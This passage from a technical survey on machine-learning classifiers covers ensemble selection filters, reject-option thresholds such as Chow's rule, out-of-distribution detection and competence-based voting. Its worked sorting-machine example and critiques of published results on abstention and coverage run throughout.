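| Vehicle | 81.2 | 80.3 | 71.7 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| Average of nine | 78.4 | 80.6 | 82.3 | 80.4 | 82.1 |

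The gain is steady on Pima and much larger on Image Segmentation. The Image Segmentation gain depends heavily on the filter's k, however, and Cruz and colleagues do not explain why k = 1 worked so much better than k = 3. On Optical Digits, the adaptive distance alone worked better than any combination with the filter, and they suggest that the filter had removed important examples.

On Vehicle, adding the k = 1 filter to the adaptive distance lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. With k = 1, the filter deletes every correct example whose nearest neighbour is a stray. In the table of adaptive distances, it would probably delete the example at (−2.3, 0.2) along with the stray. With k = 3, it would keep that example because the other two neighbours would outvote the stray.

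The Image Segmentation data set has a large effect on the averages. Without it, KNORA-Eliminate averages 80.8%, the adaptive distance alone 82.4%, and DES-FA with k = 3 also 82.4%, so on the other eight data sets the filter added nothing on average to the adaptive distance. The best k varied from one data set to another, and choosing it after seeing the test results makes the method look better than it would be in use.

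### FIRE-DES and FIRE-DES++

A member that gives every neighbour the same label can score well wherever one class is common. FIRE-DES excludes such members before a selection rule such as KNORA-Eliminate runs. If the neighbours belong to more than one class, a member stays only if it correctly labels both neighbours in at least one pair from different classes, called "frienemies". If no member meets this condition, all of them stay.

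Oliveira (2018), in *FIRE-DES and FIRE-DES++*, distinguishes three kinds of neighbourhood. A safe region contains examples of only one class, an indecision region lies at the border between classes, and a noisy region has at least one example of one class inside the area of another. FIRE-DES treats a noisy region as an indecision region, since both contain two classes. For the part at (−2, 0), every pair of neighbours from different classes includes the stray. The two plain members misclassify the stray, so FIRE-DES excludes them and keeps only the overfitted member. Even KNORA-Union, which classified the part correctly before this exclusion, now assigns it to class B.

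FIRE-DES can also make the opposite mistake. If data are sparse, an input near a border may have neighbours of only one class, and the method then excludes no classifiers.

Cruz, Oliveira and colleagues (2018), in *FIRE-DES++*, added two steps to address these problems. An edited nearest neighbour filter first cleans the selection set, and the system then takes an equal number of neighbours from each class. They tested the steps separately and together with eight selection methods on 64 two-class data sets. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that the ensemble gives a random example of one class a higher score for that class than a random example of the other. The averages, in percent, include:

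| Steps added to ordinary selection | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 80.61 |
| Excluding members (FIRE-DES) | 81.18 |
| Equal neighbours from each class | 81.37 |
| Filter | 82.13 |
| Excluding members and filter | 82.70 |
| All three (FIRE-DES++) | 82.95 |

The filter alone accounts for about two thirds of the gain, and in a comparison of ranks it was not significantly worse than all three steps together. When FIRE-DES++ replaced FIRE-DES, KNORA-Eliminate improved by 2.9 points and KNORA-Union by only 1.5. This fits the worked example, in which a single stray point can decide the outcome under KNORA-Eliminate but not under KNORA-Union. Local class accuracy did not improve.

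More than 40 of the 64 data sets are variants of just three collections, on glass, yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*, so the evidence is narrower than it would be from 64 unrelated data sets. The relative neighbourhood graph did best in the earlier comparison of six filters, but here the edited nearest neighbour filter did better than the graph. The two studies cleaned the data slightly differently and used different measures, so neither filter is clearly better.

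### Trimming by density

The edited nearest neighbour filter would not remove the first example's stray point at (0, 10), because the point has the same label, class A, as its nearest neighbours, even though they are about seven units away. Removing it requires a filter that uses distance.

Trust Score, which ALICE was tested against, begins with such a filter. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) measure how far each example is from the tenth nearest example of its own class, then remove a fraction α of each class, starting with the largest distances. With 500 examples per class and α = 1%, the filter removes five from each, starting in class A with the stray at (0, 10). It would also remove the B-labelled stray at (−2.3, 0), because it treats the classes separately and this example is far from the rest of class B.

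The score of an input is then

(distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class) / (distance to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class).

The sorting classifier labels the point (0, 9) as A. Without the filter, the nearest class A example is the stray, one unit away, and the nearest class B example is about seven units away, so the score is about 7, which suggests the label is trustworthy. With the filter, the nearest class A example is about six units away and the score falls to just over 1, so the evidence hardly favours A over B.

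Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the shapes of the classes, a high score means that the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means that it probably disagrees. Agreement does not guarantee a correct label, because even the best possible classifier is wrong 40% of the time at x1 = 1.9. In experiments, the score identified correct labels better than the classifier's own confidence did when the number of features was small or moderate. When it was very large, the result depended on which features were used to measure distance. The scores were not very sensitive to α, and on larger data sets the researchers skipped the filter and still got reasonable results.

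A one-class support vector machine has a form of trimming built in, because its user sets a limit, usually written ν, on the share of training examples that may fall outside the region. If ν is too small to leave out even one example, the region has to include (0, 10), and it forms a separate part around that point. With ν = 1%, up to ten of 1,000 examples may lie outside, and the limit also caps the weight of any single example. Trimming also works for the convex hull. If the system removes the 1% of examples in the sparsest places before drawing the hull, (0, 5) is outside again.

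All these filters rely on strays being isolated. If three mislabelled examples lie close together, each has two neighbours that share its wrong label, so the edited nearest neighbour filter with k = 3 keeps them all. A group of eleven is enough to pass a density filter that uses the distance to the tenth neighbour.

### How many errors outliers explain

Most of the sorting machine's errors occur in the strip where the classes overlap, and would occur without any outliers. In *An Instance Level Analysis of Data Complexity*, Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier examined whether this is true of real data. They defined an example's "instance hardness" as its likelihood of being misclassified, averaged over varied learning algorithms trained on other examples. Using nine algorithms and more than 190,000 examples from 64 data sets, they found that 17.5% of the examples were misclassified by at least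 half of the algorithms, and 2.3% by all nine.

To find out why some examples are hard, they compared hardness with several properties of each example. One of the strongest predictors was the share of an example's nearest neighbours from other classes, which had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the algorithms misclassified it. They concluded that overlap between classes is a main cause of errors. A mislabelled example inside another class also has neighbours that disagree with it, so this measure does not distinguish strays from ordinary overlap. But outliers that are merely far away need not be hard to classify. In the sorting example, every reasonable classifier would label (0, 10) A, so this stray distorts the estimated region without being misclassified itself.

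In *Improving Classification Accuracy by Identifying and Removing Instances that Should Be Misclassified*, Smith and Martinez compared filters that use labels with filters that use only distance or density. They trained nine algorithms on 48 data sets, with and without the examples that each filter removed. Average accuracy was 79.2% with the original training data, and two filters that ignored labels left it unchanged. It rose to 80.6% with repeated use of the edited nearest neighbour filter. It also reached 80.6% with their own filter, PRISM, which removes examples that an algorithm ought to misclassify given the rest of the data.

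On a slightly larger group of 53 data sets, PRISM raised accuracy on examples near the class borders from 69.0% to 71.6%. Smith and Martinez attribute the improvement to removing outliers that pull the decision boundary towards the wrong class during training. Such gains are worthwhile but leave most errors in place. Cleaning the selection set can matter more, because a single example there may decide which ensemble member labels an input.

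### Rare but genuine examples

A filter can delete a correct example, because the data don't show whether a stray is a mistake. Suppose the B label at (−2.3, 0) is correct because one part in a thousand comes from an old mould that makes class B parts with unusually low readings. The overfitted member is then right about these parts, and the plain members are wrong. Deleting the example raises the plain members' scores to 7/7, so the system labels every part from the old mould as class A and estimates that the plain members are always right in that region.

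Deleting the example at (0, 10) is usually less harmful. If parts with such readings are genuine, the system abstains on them, and someone has to inspect them even though the classifier might have labelled them correctly. Trimming by density therefore tends to reduce coverage, the share of inputs that the system labels. Filtering by label can instead cause confident errors on cases like the deleted examples.

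In the PRISM experiments, when the algorithms trained without the examples that PRISM removed, their accuracy on those examples fell from 16.2% to 13.4%. Smith and Martinez intended this, because they think such examples should be misclassified. They are more cautious about removing examples that are merely far from the others, because this leaves an algorithm with no information about that part of the feature space. Removing these distant examples as well as the ones PRISM identified lowered accuracy by 0.8% on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

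Rare classes are especially at risk. Smith and colleagues found an average hardness of 0.41 for examples outside the largest class of their data set, compared with 0.16 for examples in it. The edited nearest neighbour filter with k = 3 deletes any isolated pair of examples from a rare class, because only one of each example's three nearest neighbours shares its class. The filter in FIRE-DES++ therefore never deletes examples of the rarer class. This protects the part from the old mould, but also any mislabelled part in the rarer class. If B were the rarer class in the second example, the stray would remain, and KNORA-Eliminate would again choose the overfitted member.

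Another approach is to add examples of the rare classes. Cruz, Souza and colleagues (2018), in *On dynamic ensemble selection and data preprocessing for multi-class imbalance learning*, explain that when the selection set is unbalanced, most of an input's neighbours come from the common classes, so selection favours members that specialise in those classes. They tested several ways of rebalancing the data on 26 data sets and found that rebalancing is important to how well selection works. Some of these methods copy rare examples or create artificial ones between them, which gives more influence to genuine rare cases but also to labelling errors in the rare classes.

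Some recent methods judge the neighbours anew for each input instead of deleting examples permanently. Trierveiler (2025), in *Caracterização de Instâncias por índice de discriminação* (characterising examples by a discrimination index), borrows a measure from school test design of how much more often strong students answer a question correctly than weak ones. The method treats ensemble members as students and neighbours as questions, and removes neighbours that do little to separate strong members from weak ones. In tests on 30 data sets, removing them significantly improved the selection methods studied.

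The measure does not always identify a stray. In the second example, all three members classify the six class A neighbours correctly, so only the stray separates the members, and it favours the overfitted one. A larger neighbourhood would help if the overfitted member made other mistakes there. That member would then count as one of the weaker ones, and its being right about the stray would no longer make the stray look like a good question.

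Both the filters and this newer method depend on the nearest examples being similar to the input. *BPE* (2026) notes that with many features, ordinary distances become less informative and the nearest examples may be "spurious". A filter might then delete a correct example because of neighbours that have little in common with it.

Hard examples can also help a system choose how to classify new inputs. *DRES* (2025), a method for detecting fake news, records how hard each training article is to classify under several ways of converting text into features. For a new article, it uses the conversion that makes the neighbouring training articles easiest, then selects ensemble members. *On the Instance Hardness as a Decision Criterion in TinyML Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that sends easy inputs to one simple classifier and only hard ones to a full ensemble.

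The part at (−2, 0) would probably count as easy under such a scheme, since six of its seven neighbours are easy. A simple classifier would then label it A without using the overfitted member. It would wrongly give the same label to a part from the old mould with the same readings.

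## Where to set the threshold for abstaining

The methods described so far give each input a score, such as a confidence, a distance from the training data or an estimate of competence. A system needs a threshold on this score to decide whether to label the input or abstain. A stricter threshold prevents more errors but lowers coverage.

### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold for a classifier whose probability of being right is exactly known. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the label is right with probability p, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the system should abstain when 1 − p is greater than c, that is, when

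p < 1 − c.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for any number of classes, where p is the probability of the most likely class, and lets c vary from input to input.

With c = 0.2, the system gives a label only if p is at least 0.8. In the sorting example, the exact formula reaches 0.8 at a distance of 0.35 from the decision boundary, so the machine abstains when x1 is between 1.65 and 2.35. For 10,000 ordinary parts, the expected results are:

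| Rule | Errors | Abstentions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every part | 228 | 0 | 228 |
| Chow's rule with the exact probability | 95 | 397 | 174 |
| Chow's rule with the learned confidence | 35 | 921 | 220 |

The last row uses the learned score 2(x1 − 2), which is half as steep as the exact formula. Its confidence reaches 0.8 only at a distance of 0.69, where the label is right 94% of the time. The machine therefore abstains on many parts it would have labelled correctly, and most of the saving disappears.

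The rule only requires the estimate of p to be on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that once p is known to exceed 0.8, it makes no difference whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

Outside the competence region, confidence can be far on the wrong side of the threshold. When the first sensor sticks at 12, the learned confidence differs from 1 by about two billionths, so the machine labels every part. Half the labels are wrong, giving an average loss of 0.5 per part, compared with 0.2 for abstaining. Lowering c would help only if it fell below two billionths. On the night shift, the machine makes the opposite error at x1 = 1.9, where it abstains although all its labels would have been right.

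The costs can also be hard to state. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that the costs of errors and abstentions may be in different units, such as harm to patients and hours of a doctor's time. An engineer can instead fix a minimum coverage and minimise the errors, or fix a maximum error rate and maximise the coverage. Both methods still require knowing the probability of an error at each input.

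### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. "Ambiguity rejection" applies where the classifier cannot recover the relation between features and labels, either because the classes overlap, as they do around x1 = 2, or because the classifier is too simple, such as one that draws a straight line where the best boundary bends. More training data would solve neither problem. "Novelty rejection" applies to inputs very different from the training examples, which can come from broken sensors, gradual changes in the source or deliberate manipulation.

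In the sorting example, a threshold on confidence handles only ambiguity, and a threshold on distance handles only novelty. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a stand-alone filter, which examines inputs before they reach the classifier, typically handles only novelty because it has no access to the classifier's output. However, engineers can add such a filter to an existing system without changing the classifier.

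Chow's comparison of losses justifies abstaining on an ambiguous input because nearby labelled examples show how often the classifier is wrong. An unfamiliar input such as (0, 30) has no labelled examples nearby, so p is unknown. Justifying abstention there requires an assumption about how the classifier behaves far from its training data.

### Regions defined by an incompetence score

Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, tested this assumption on inputs from new sources, such as cartoons given to a classifier trained on photographs, paintings and sketches. Almost every such input is out-of-distribution, and a system that rejected them all would be useless, so they wanted to accept the ones the classifier could still label correctly.

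They use an incompetence score s(x), a number that should rise as the classifier's chance of being right falls. For a threshold α, the estimated competence region is

X(α) = {x : s(x) ≤ α}.

Any score defines a competence region, so the score must also meet a requirement. As the threshold α rises and the region grows, accuracy inside it must fall steadily for any mild change of source that keeps the same classes. If a score meets this requirement, lowering α always improves accuracy but reduces coverage. When α is very large, the region contains every input, and its accuracy equals the overall accuracy on the new source.

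The requirement concerns average accuracy, whereas the definition in the first section applies to each input. A region can be 90% accurate overall even if the classifier is right only half the time on inputs at the region's edge. Chow's rule with c = 0.2 would exclude those inputs.

Müller and colleagues choose α by the usual convention of accepting 95% of familiar inputs. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) explain in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?* that this amounts to a statistical test of the hypothesis that an input is familiar, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The convention is popular partly because it requires no unfamiliar examples. But it doesn't depend on how serious an error would be or how often the classifier makes one.

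### The 2,592 experiments

Müller and colleagues used six image collections, each divided into several sources, or domains. For each task they trained a classifier on all but one domain of a collection and tested it on the remaining one. They ran 2,592 experiments, one for each combination of 32 tasks, nine classifiers and nine scores. The table shows results for three scores at the 95% threshold. Each cell gives the median gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over labelling every input from the new domain, followed by the median coverage in that domain.

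| Collection | Nearest-neighbour distance | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | +11, 66% | +7, 84% | +1, 80% |
| OfficeHome | +8, 82% | +8, 84% | +1, 91% |
| VLCS | +2, 87% | +2, 93% | 0, 93% |
| TerraIncognita | +32, 37% | +4, 85% | +5, 62% |
| DomainNet | +4, 85% | +3, 94% | −1, 92% |
| SVIRO | +4, 28% | +4, 60% | +2, 20% |

The largest gain was on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras in different places. The nearest-neighbour score raised accuracy by 32 points but kept only 37% of the images, and only 14% at one location. Accuracy on the images it kept was still 8 points below accuracy on familiar data. Softmax kept 85% of the images, but accuracy rose by 4 points and was still 38 points below accuracy on familiar data.

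The same 95% threshold was far stricter for one score than for the other, so these results don't show that the nearest-neighbour score ranks images much better. Müller and colleagues examined this effect for two similar scores. On TerraIncognita, ViM, which combines the class scores with a measure of how unusual the features are, gained 28 points with 41% coverage, while the largest class score alone gained 5 points with 85% coverage. But over the full range of thresholds, the two had a similar trade-off between accuracy and coverage on this collection, so much of the difference came from where the threshold fell.

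The better threshold depends on how bad an abstention is compared with an error. Suppose a classifier would label about half of 100 photographs from a new location correctly. With the nearest-neighbour threshold, it labels 37 at 82% accuracy, so it makes about 7 errors and abstains on 63. With the softmax threshold, it labels 85 at 54% accuracy, so it makes about 39 errors and abstains on 15. The nearest-neighbour threshold is better unless an abstention is more than about two thirds as bad as an error. But if an abstention is a fifth as bad as an error (c = 0.2), this threshold is only slightly better than abstaining on all 100 photographs, with a total equivalent to 19.3 errors rather than 20.

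The Mahalanobis distance gained at most 2 points on five of the six collections. The experiments used the original version, without the division by feature length that Müller and Hein later introduced. Some scores also failed the requirement that accuracy fall as the threshold rises; one that modelled the features as a mixture of bell curves failed it in several domains. In one domain of VLCS, no threshold brought accuracy up to its level on familiar data, even with the better scores.

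Six of the nine classifiers had been trained with methods meant to make them robust to new domains. None of the six was consistently more accurate than a classifier with ordinary training, either inside the competence region or across all inputs. A good score for deciding which inputs to accept could still improve accuracy.

### Unknown classes and a target accuracy

In those experiments, every image belonged to a class on the classifier's list. For 16 of the domains, Müller and colleagues also added images from unlisted classes, up to a quarter of the total. If a score rejects these images, its gain in accuracy should grow as their share rises. ViM's gain grew significantly more than that of other scores. The nearest-neighbour score showed the same tendency, but its results varied too much to be conclusive. Softmax and the largest class score were worse at rejecting images from unlisted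 classes, but they kept more of the correctly labelled images from listed ones.

Müller and colleagues then tried to choose a threshold that would guarantee a target accuracy. Using familiar data, they trained a small model to convert each score into an estimated probability of error,

P(label is wrong | s(x)),

with the constraint that the estimate can never fall as the score rises. The system accepts an input if the estimate is at most 1 minus the classifier's accuracy on familiar data. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, this is Chow's rule with c = 0.1. If the estimates are correct, accuracy inside the region must be at least 90%, because no accepted input has an error probability above 10%.

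In new domains, ViM usually reached the target but with low coverage. The largest class score kept more images but often missed the target, particularly on TerraIncognita. ViM also failed in some domains, and Müller and colleagues call the method tentative. It assumes that a given score corresponds to the same probability of error in the new domain as in the old ones, which they couldn't check without labels from the new domain.

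### Base rates

Even a good detector can flag mostly ordinary inputs if unfamiliar ones are rare. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are unfamiliar. A threshold that keeps 95% of ordinary inputs and catches 90% of unfamiliar ones gives:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

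Only 15% of the flagged inputs are unfamiliar. If 10% of all inputs were unfamiliar, the same detector would flag 900 unfamiliar inputs and 450 ordinary ones, so two thirds of the flagged inputs would be unfamiliar.

With c = 0.2, abstaining on the 585 flagged inputs counts as much as 117 errors. If the classifier would have mislabeled all 90 unfamiliar inputs among them, abstaining prevents 90 errors. The threshold is therefore justified only if it also prevents at least 27 errors among the 495 ordinary inputs, an error rate of about 5.5%. A classifier that is right 98% of the time would not make that many errors on those inputs if the distance score were unrelated to its ordinary mistakes.

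An engineer with labelled examples of errors can choose a threshold by testing many values. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) compared ways of choosing it in 216 cases, covering new classes, altered images and deliberate attacks. The best thresholds came from combining familiar data with examples of the specific problem the system would face. Adding examples of eight other problems made the results worse, because the scores became so spread out that no threshold suited that problem. When the problem was unknown in advance, familiar data alone worked better.

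Dang and colleagues mainly recommend maximising the geometric mean of the share of errors that the system rejects and the share of correct labels that it keeps. The resulting thresholds scored better on this measure than the usual 95% threshold. But the measure does not depend on how common errors are. If 1% of 10,000 labels are wrong, a threshold that rejects 90% of the errors and keeps 90% of the correct labels scores 0.9, yet it rejects 990 correct labels to prevent 90 errors. Under Chow's rule, this would be acceptable only if abstaining did very little harm compared with an error.

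### What out-of-distribution detection measures

Müller and colleagues judged scores by whether the accepted labels were right, while most tests of out-of-distribution detectors count only the unfamiliar images they catch. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a system meant to prevent errors should be judged by the errors it catches.

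When photographs from CIFAR-10 are brightened in three steps, a network's accuracy falls from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. There is no obvious point at which the photographs become out-of-distribution. A detector that rejected every photograph at the first step would discard about four correct labels for every error.

Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect detector, which rejects every unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) image and accepts every familiar one. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, it still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in at least half the tests, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. With altered images, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many images that the classifier had labeled correctly. When they compared six real detectors, the ranking depended on whether the detectors were scored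 on finding unfamiliar images or on finding the classifier's errors.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) make the same objection in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They point out that the usual tests reward a detector for accepting a familiar image even if the classifier mislabels it. They compared how well scores from several research fields detected errors, and plain softmax confidence did best overall. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts the distinction for camera-based systems that help aircraft land.

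In 2025, Li and colleagues raised a different objection, that detectors built on a classifier do not measure whether an input comes from another distribution. Low confidence means that the classifier does not clearly favor one label, which also happens with familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, and networks are less confident about them. Conversely, detectors using confidence-based scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images at the 95% threshold, on average across 14 networks.

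The two objections can lead to opposite verdicts on the same result. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the 95% threshold, it accepted over 95% of the examples from a different collection, SNLI. This is a failure if the goal is to recognise examples from a new source. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have labelled many of these examples correctly, and rejecting them all would have discarded those correct answers.

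### Replies to the objections

For new classes, the two questions largely have the same answer, since any label the classifier gives is wrong. Guérin and colleagues accept this, and they don't propose abandoning the existing detectors, whose scores can also predict errors if researchers test them on that task. They do recommend that a detector that draws boxes around the training examples leave out those the classifier mislabels, since these often lie far from the rest of their class. In their tests, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

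Another reply is that better training could make detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested several such remedies. One trains the classifier to make uncertain predictions on a collection of outliers. This improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. A second adds an "other" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

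Modelling the density of the training data does not solve the problem either. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The points −3 and 3 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so a density threshold accepts both or rejects both. But at 3, unfamiliar inputs are about 55 times as dense as familiar ones, while at −3, familiar inputs are about 3,000 times as dense as unfamiliar ones. Deciding which kind an input is requires the ratio of the two densities, and the training data provide only the density of familiar inputs.

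Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, show how the ratio and the risk of error fit into one rule. Let r(x) be the probability that the label is wrong if x is familiar, g(x) the density of unfamiliar inputs at x divided by that of familiar ones, and π the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar. If labelling an unfamiliar input costs 1 and abstaining on it costs nothing, the best score is

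s(x) = r(x) + g(x) · π / (1 − π),

and the system should abstain when s(x) exceeds c, the cost of abstaining on a familiar input. If there are no unfamiliar inputs, π is 0 and the formula reduces to Chow's rule.

The threshold also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. At the centre of a cluster in the sorting example, r(x) is close to 0. With c = 0.2 and 1% unfamiliar inputs, the machine should abstain there only if unfamiliar inputs are at least 20 times as dense as familiar ones. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, a ratio of 1.8 is enough.

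In practice r, g and π are all unknown. Franc and colleagues therefore add two existing scores, one good at detecting errors and the other at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with an adjustable weight. They report that such combinations consistently did better than single scores. Li and colleagues found that adding a Mahalanobis distance to confidence helped some networks on some collections but had no consistent advantage. The formula also penalises every label given to an unfamiliar input equally, right or wrong, so it would penalise the sorting machine for labelling the new supplier's parts at −6, although those labels are always right.

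### Recent comparisons

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons and concludes that elaborate scores rarely detect errors better than simple ones based on the classifier's output. It also cites a study of medical images whose sources had changed, in which no single score was consistently best.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested whether adding distance from the centre of the predicted class to confidence improves error detection on familiar images. The classifier was a network with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its confidence was lower for a random error than for a random right answer 92.3% of the time. The error was farther from the centre of its predicted class 82.2% of the time. Entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads probability over the classes, separated errors from right answers as well as confidence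 did. With all three combined, the error scored as more suspicious 88.1% of the time, less often than with confidence alone.

Gogulapati also chose thresholds with a statistical guarantee that at most 5% of accepted labels would be wrong, as long as future images came from the same source. With 1,000 labelled images for choosing the threshold, thresholding entropy accepted 84.8% of test images and thresholding the combination of three scores accepted 80.6%. About 2% of the accepted labels were wrong in both cases.

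With only 250 labelled images, neither distance nor the combination could meet the guarantee. The method corrected for the 315 possible rules, so that a rule could not pass merely because there were many to try. To pass, a rule therefore had to accept at least 171 of the 250 images with no errors, or at least 220 with one. A score that gives even a few misclassified images a low value cannot pass this test. The study used one network, one data set and a deliberately simple distance, and it included no images from a new source.

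*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies networks that classify the rows of tables they have not seen before. It uses two signals to judge whole batches of data from a new source. The first measures how much the features have changed, and can be large even when accuracy is unaffected. The second measures how far average confidence has fallen, which tracks the loss of accuracy under certain assumptions. One assumption is that on very unfamiliar inputs, the network settles on a constant prediction with a confidence that matches how often it is right. The stuck sensor violates this assumption. It would raise the sorting classifier's average confidence while lowering its accuracy, so the second signal would give no warning.

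## Deciding which ensemble members may vote

A threshold can make a whole system abstain, but a system with several classifiers can also apply a threshold to each ensemble member and ignore only the members that fail it. Many ensembles instead follow the most confident member, even when the input is outside that member's competence region.

### Following the most confident member

Suppose the sorting machine uses two classifiers. M1 is the one we have used so far, with the score 2(x1 − 2). M2 comes from another factory, where class A parts cluster around x1 = −8 and class B parts around x1 = −4. M2's decision boundary is at x1 = −6, and its score is 2(x1 + 6). Each classifier is accurate on parts from its own factory.

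An ordinary class A part arrives with the readings (1, 0). M1 labels it A with 88% confidence, and M2 labels it B with 99.9999% confidence. M2 is more confident because the part is seven units from M2's boundary and only one unit from M1's. The system follows M2 and mislabels the part. It makes the same mistake with every class A part that reads above −2, which is 98% of them.

Inputs outside a member's region are often far from its decision boundary, so its confidence there is high. With two members and two classes, averaging the confidences doesn't help, because the average always gives the same label as the more confident member. Adding members can make the problem worse, since each new one may have the highest confidence on inputs far outside its region.

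### McFadden's competence filter

McFadden (2025), in *Competence Measure Enhanced Ensemble Learning Voting Schemes*, proposes removing such members before the vote:

1. Every member labels the input. If they all agree, the system gives that label.
2. If they disagree, the system computes a competence score for each member and drops those whose score is below their own threshold.
3. If the remaining members still disagree, or if none remain, the system uses an ordinary voting rule, such as following the highest confidence.

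The competence score is ALICE, which combines how familiar an input is with how likely the member's output is to be good enough. For the part at (1, 0), M1's score is 0.79, as calculated earlier. M2's score is nearly zero because the part is five standard deviations from the nearest cluster in M2's training data. With thresholds of 0.5, the system drops M2 and gives the part its correct label, A.

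McFadden's own example has two classifiers. Classifier 1 labels an input A with a confidence of 0.6, and Classifier 2 labels it B with a confidence of 0.7. The last column of the table adds a variant that abstains when no member is competent:

| Competent members | McFadden's scheme | Variant that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 only | A | A |
| Both | B, by highest confidence | B |
| Neither | B, by highest confidence | no label |

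When neither classifier is competent, the scheme gives the same label as when both are competent. Under Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 0.2, Classifier 2's 70% confidence is too low to justify a label, and its low competence score is a reason to doubt even that figure. McFadden suggests looking for inputs on which no member is competent while developing an ensemble, so that engineers can fill the gaps.

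The scheme also accepts unanimous labels without checking competence. When the first sensor sticks at 12, M1 and M2 both assign label B to every part. Both models would have ALICE scores near zero, but the system never computes those scores, and half its labels are wrong. To abstain outside its members' competence regions, a system has to check their scores even when they agree.

### The health-survey test

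McFadden tested the scheme on 253,680 interviews from a 2015 US health survey. The task was to predict whether a person had diabetes or prediabetes, and about 84% of the respondents reported no diabetes. The ensemble consisted of two random forests of 100 decision trees each. Classifier 1 used the ten survey answers most closely correlated with diabetes, and Classifier 2 used only the top five.

The two forests agreed on 72,070 of 76,411 test cases (94.3%) and were more accurate on these cases than overall. On each of the other 4,341 cases, exactly one forest was right, because there are only two labels. The competence filter did better than following the more confident forest, both for people with diabetes and for people without it. Since the two rules give the same label whenever the forests agree, their overall accuracy can differ by at most 5.7 percentage points.

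This is weak evidence that the filter detects when a member is outside its region, because both forests and the test set came from the same survey, so the test included no inputs from a new source. McFadden chose the thresholds, 0.5 for Classifier 1 and 0.2 for Classifier 2, by inspecting the scores of 5,000 training examples, and leaves automating this step to future work. Classifier 1's scores were spread roughly evenly around 0.5, so its threshold would remove about half its votes on similar data.

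Classifier 1 was also the less accurate forest, so the filter may have gained simply by ignoring it more often, without judging individual inputs well. Comparing the filter with a rule that always follows Classifier 2 would test this, but McFadden compared it only with the highest-confidence rule, on this one data set.

The size of the test set does not match the described sampling either. According to McFadden, each forest was trained on a different random 60% of the data, and 30% remained for testing. But two independent 60% samples leave only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the data unused, or about 40,600 records. Perhaps McFadden set the test records aside first and drew both samples from the other 70%. The test would then be fair, but each forest would share about 86% of its training records with the other, so their regions could not differ much. If the samples were independent, at least 35,800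 of the test cases were also used to train at least one of the forests, and the reported accuracy is too high.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

McFadden's scheme checks competence only when members disagree, so it matters how reliably disagreement reveals errors. Suppose two members of the sorting ensemble have slightly tilted boundaries, x1 = 2 + 0.1·x2 and x1 = 2 − 0.1·x2. They disagree on only about 1% of ordinary parts. But at x2 = 30 the boundaries are at x1 = 5 and x1 = −1, so one member labels the input (0, 30) A and the other labels it B. The training data constrain both boundaries near the clusters, but small differences between them grow with distance.

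However, at (12, 0) both members output B, so comparing their outputs does not reveal the sensor fault. They also agree on the class C parts near (0, 0), because neither has C on its list. Members that learn from the same data, or have the same design flaw, can make the same errors.

Researchers have studied this mainly in deep ensembles, groups of neural networks with the same design but different random starting weights. *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) cites some earlier studies which found that such ensembles give useful estimates of uncertainty and better predictions on changed data. It also cites later work that questioned how general these benefits are and found that a single larger network sometimes does as well.

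Theisen and colleagues' own measurements show how many errors the members share. Let e be the members' average error rate and D the rate at which two randomly chosen members disagree. Whenever exactly one of the two is wrong, they disagree, so

P(both are wrong) ≥ e − D/2.

If D is smaller than e, the probability that both are wrong is more than e/2, so when one member is wrong, another is more likely than not to be wrong too. With only two classes, they then give the same wrong label.

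When Theisen and colleagues combined 25 versions of the language model BERT, the disagreement rate D was smaller than the error rate e on all seven language tasks. With image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, this happened only when every network fitted its training data perfectly. Large networks often do, so their agreement can be least informative in the setting where deep ensembles are most common.

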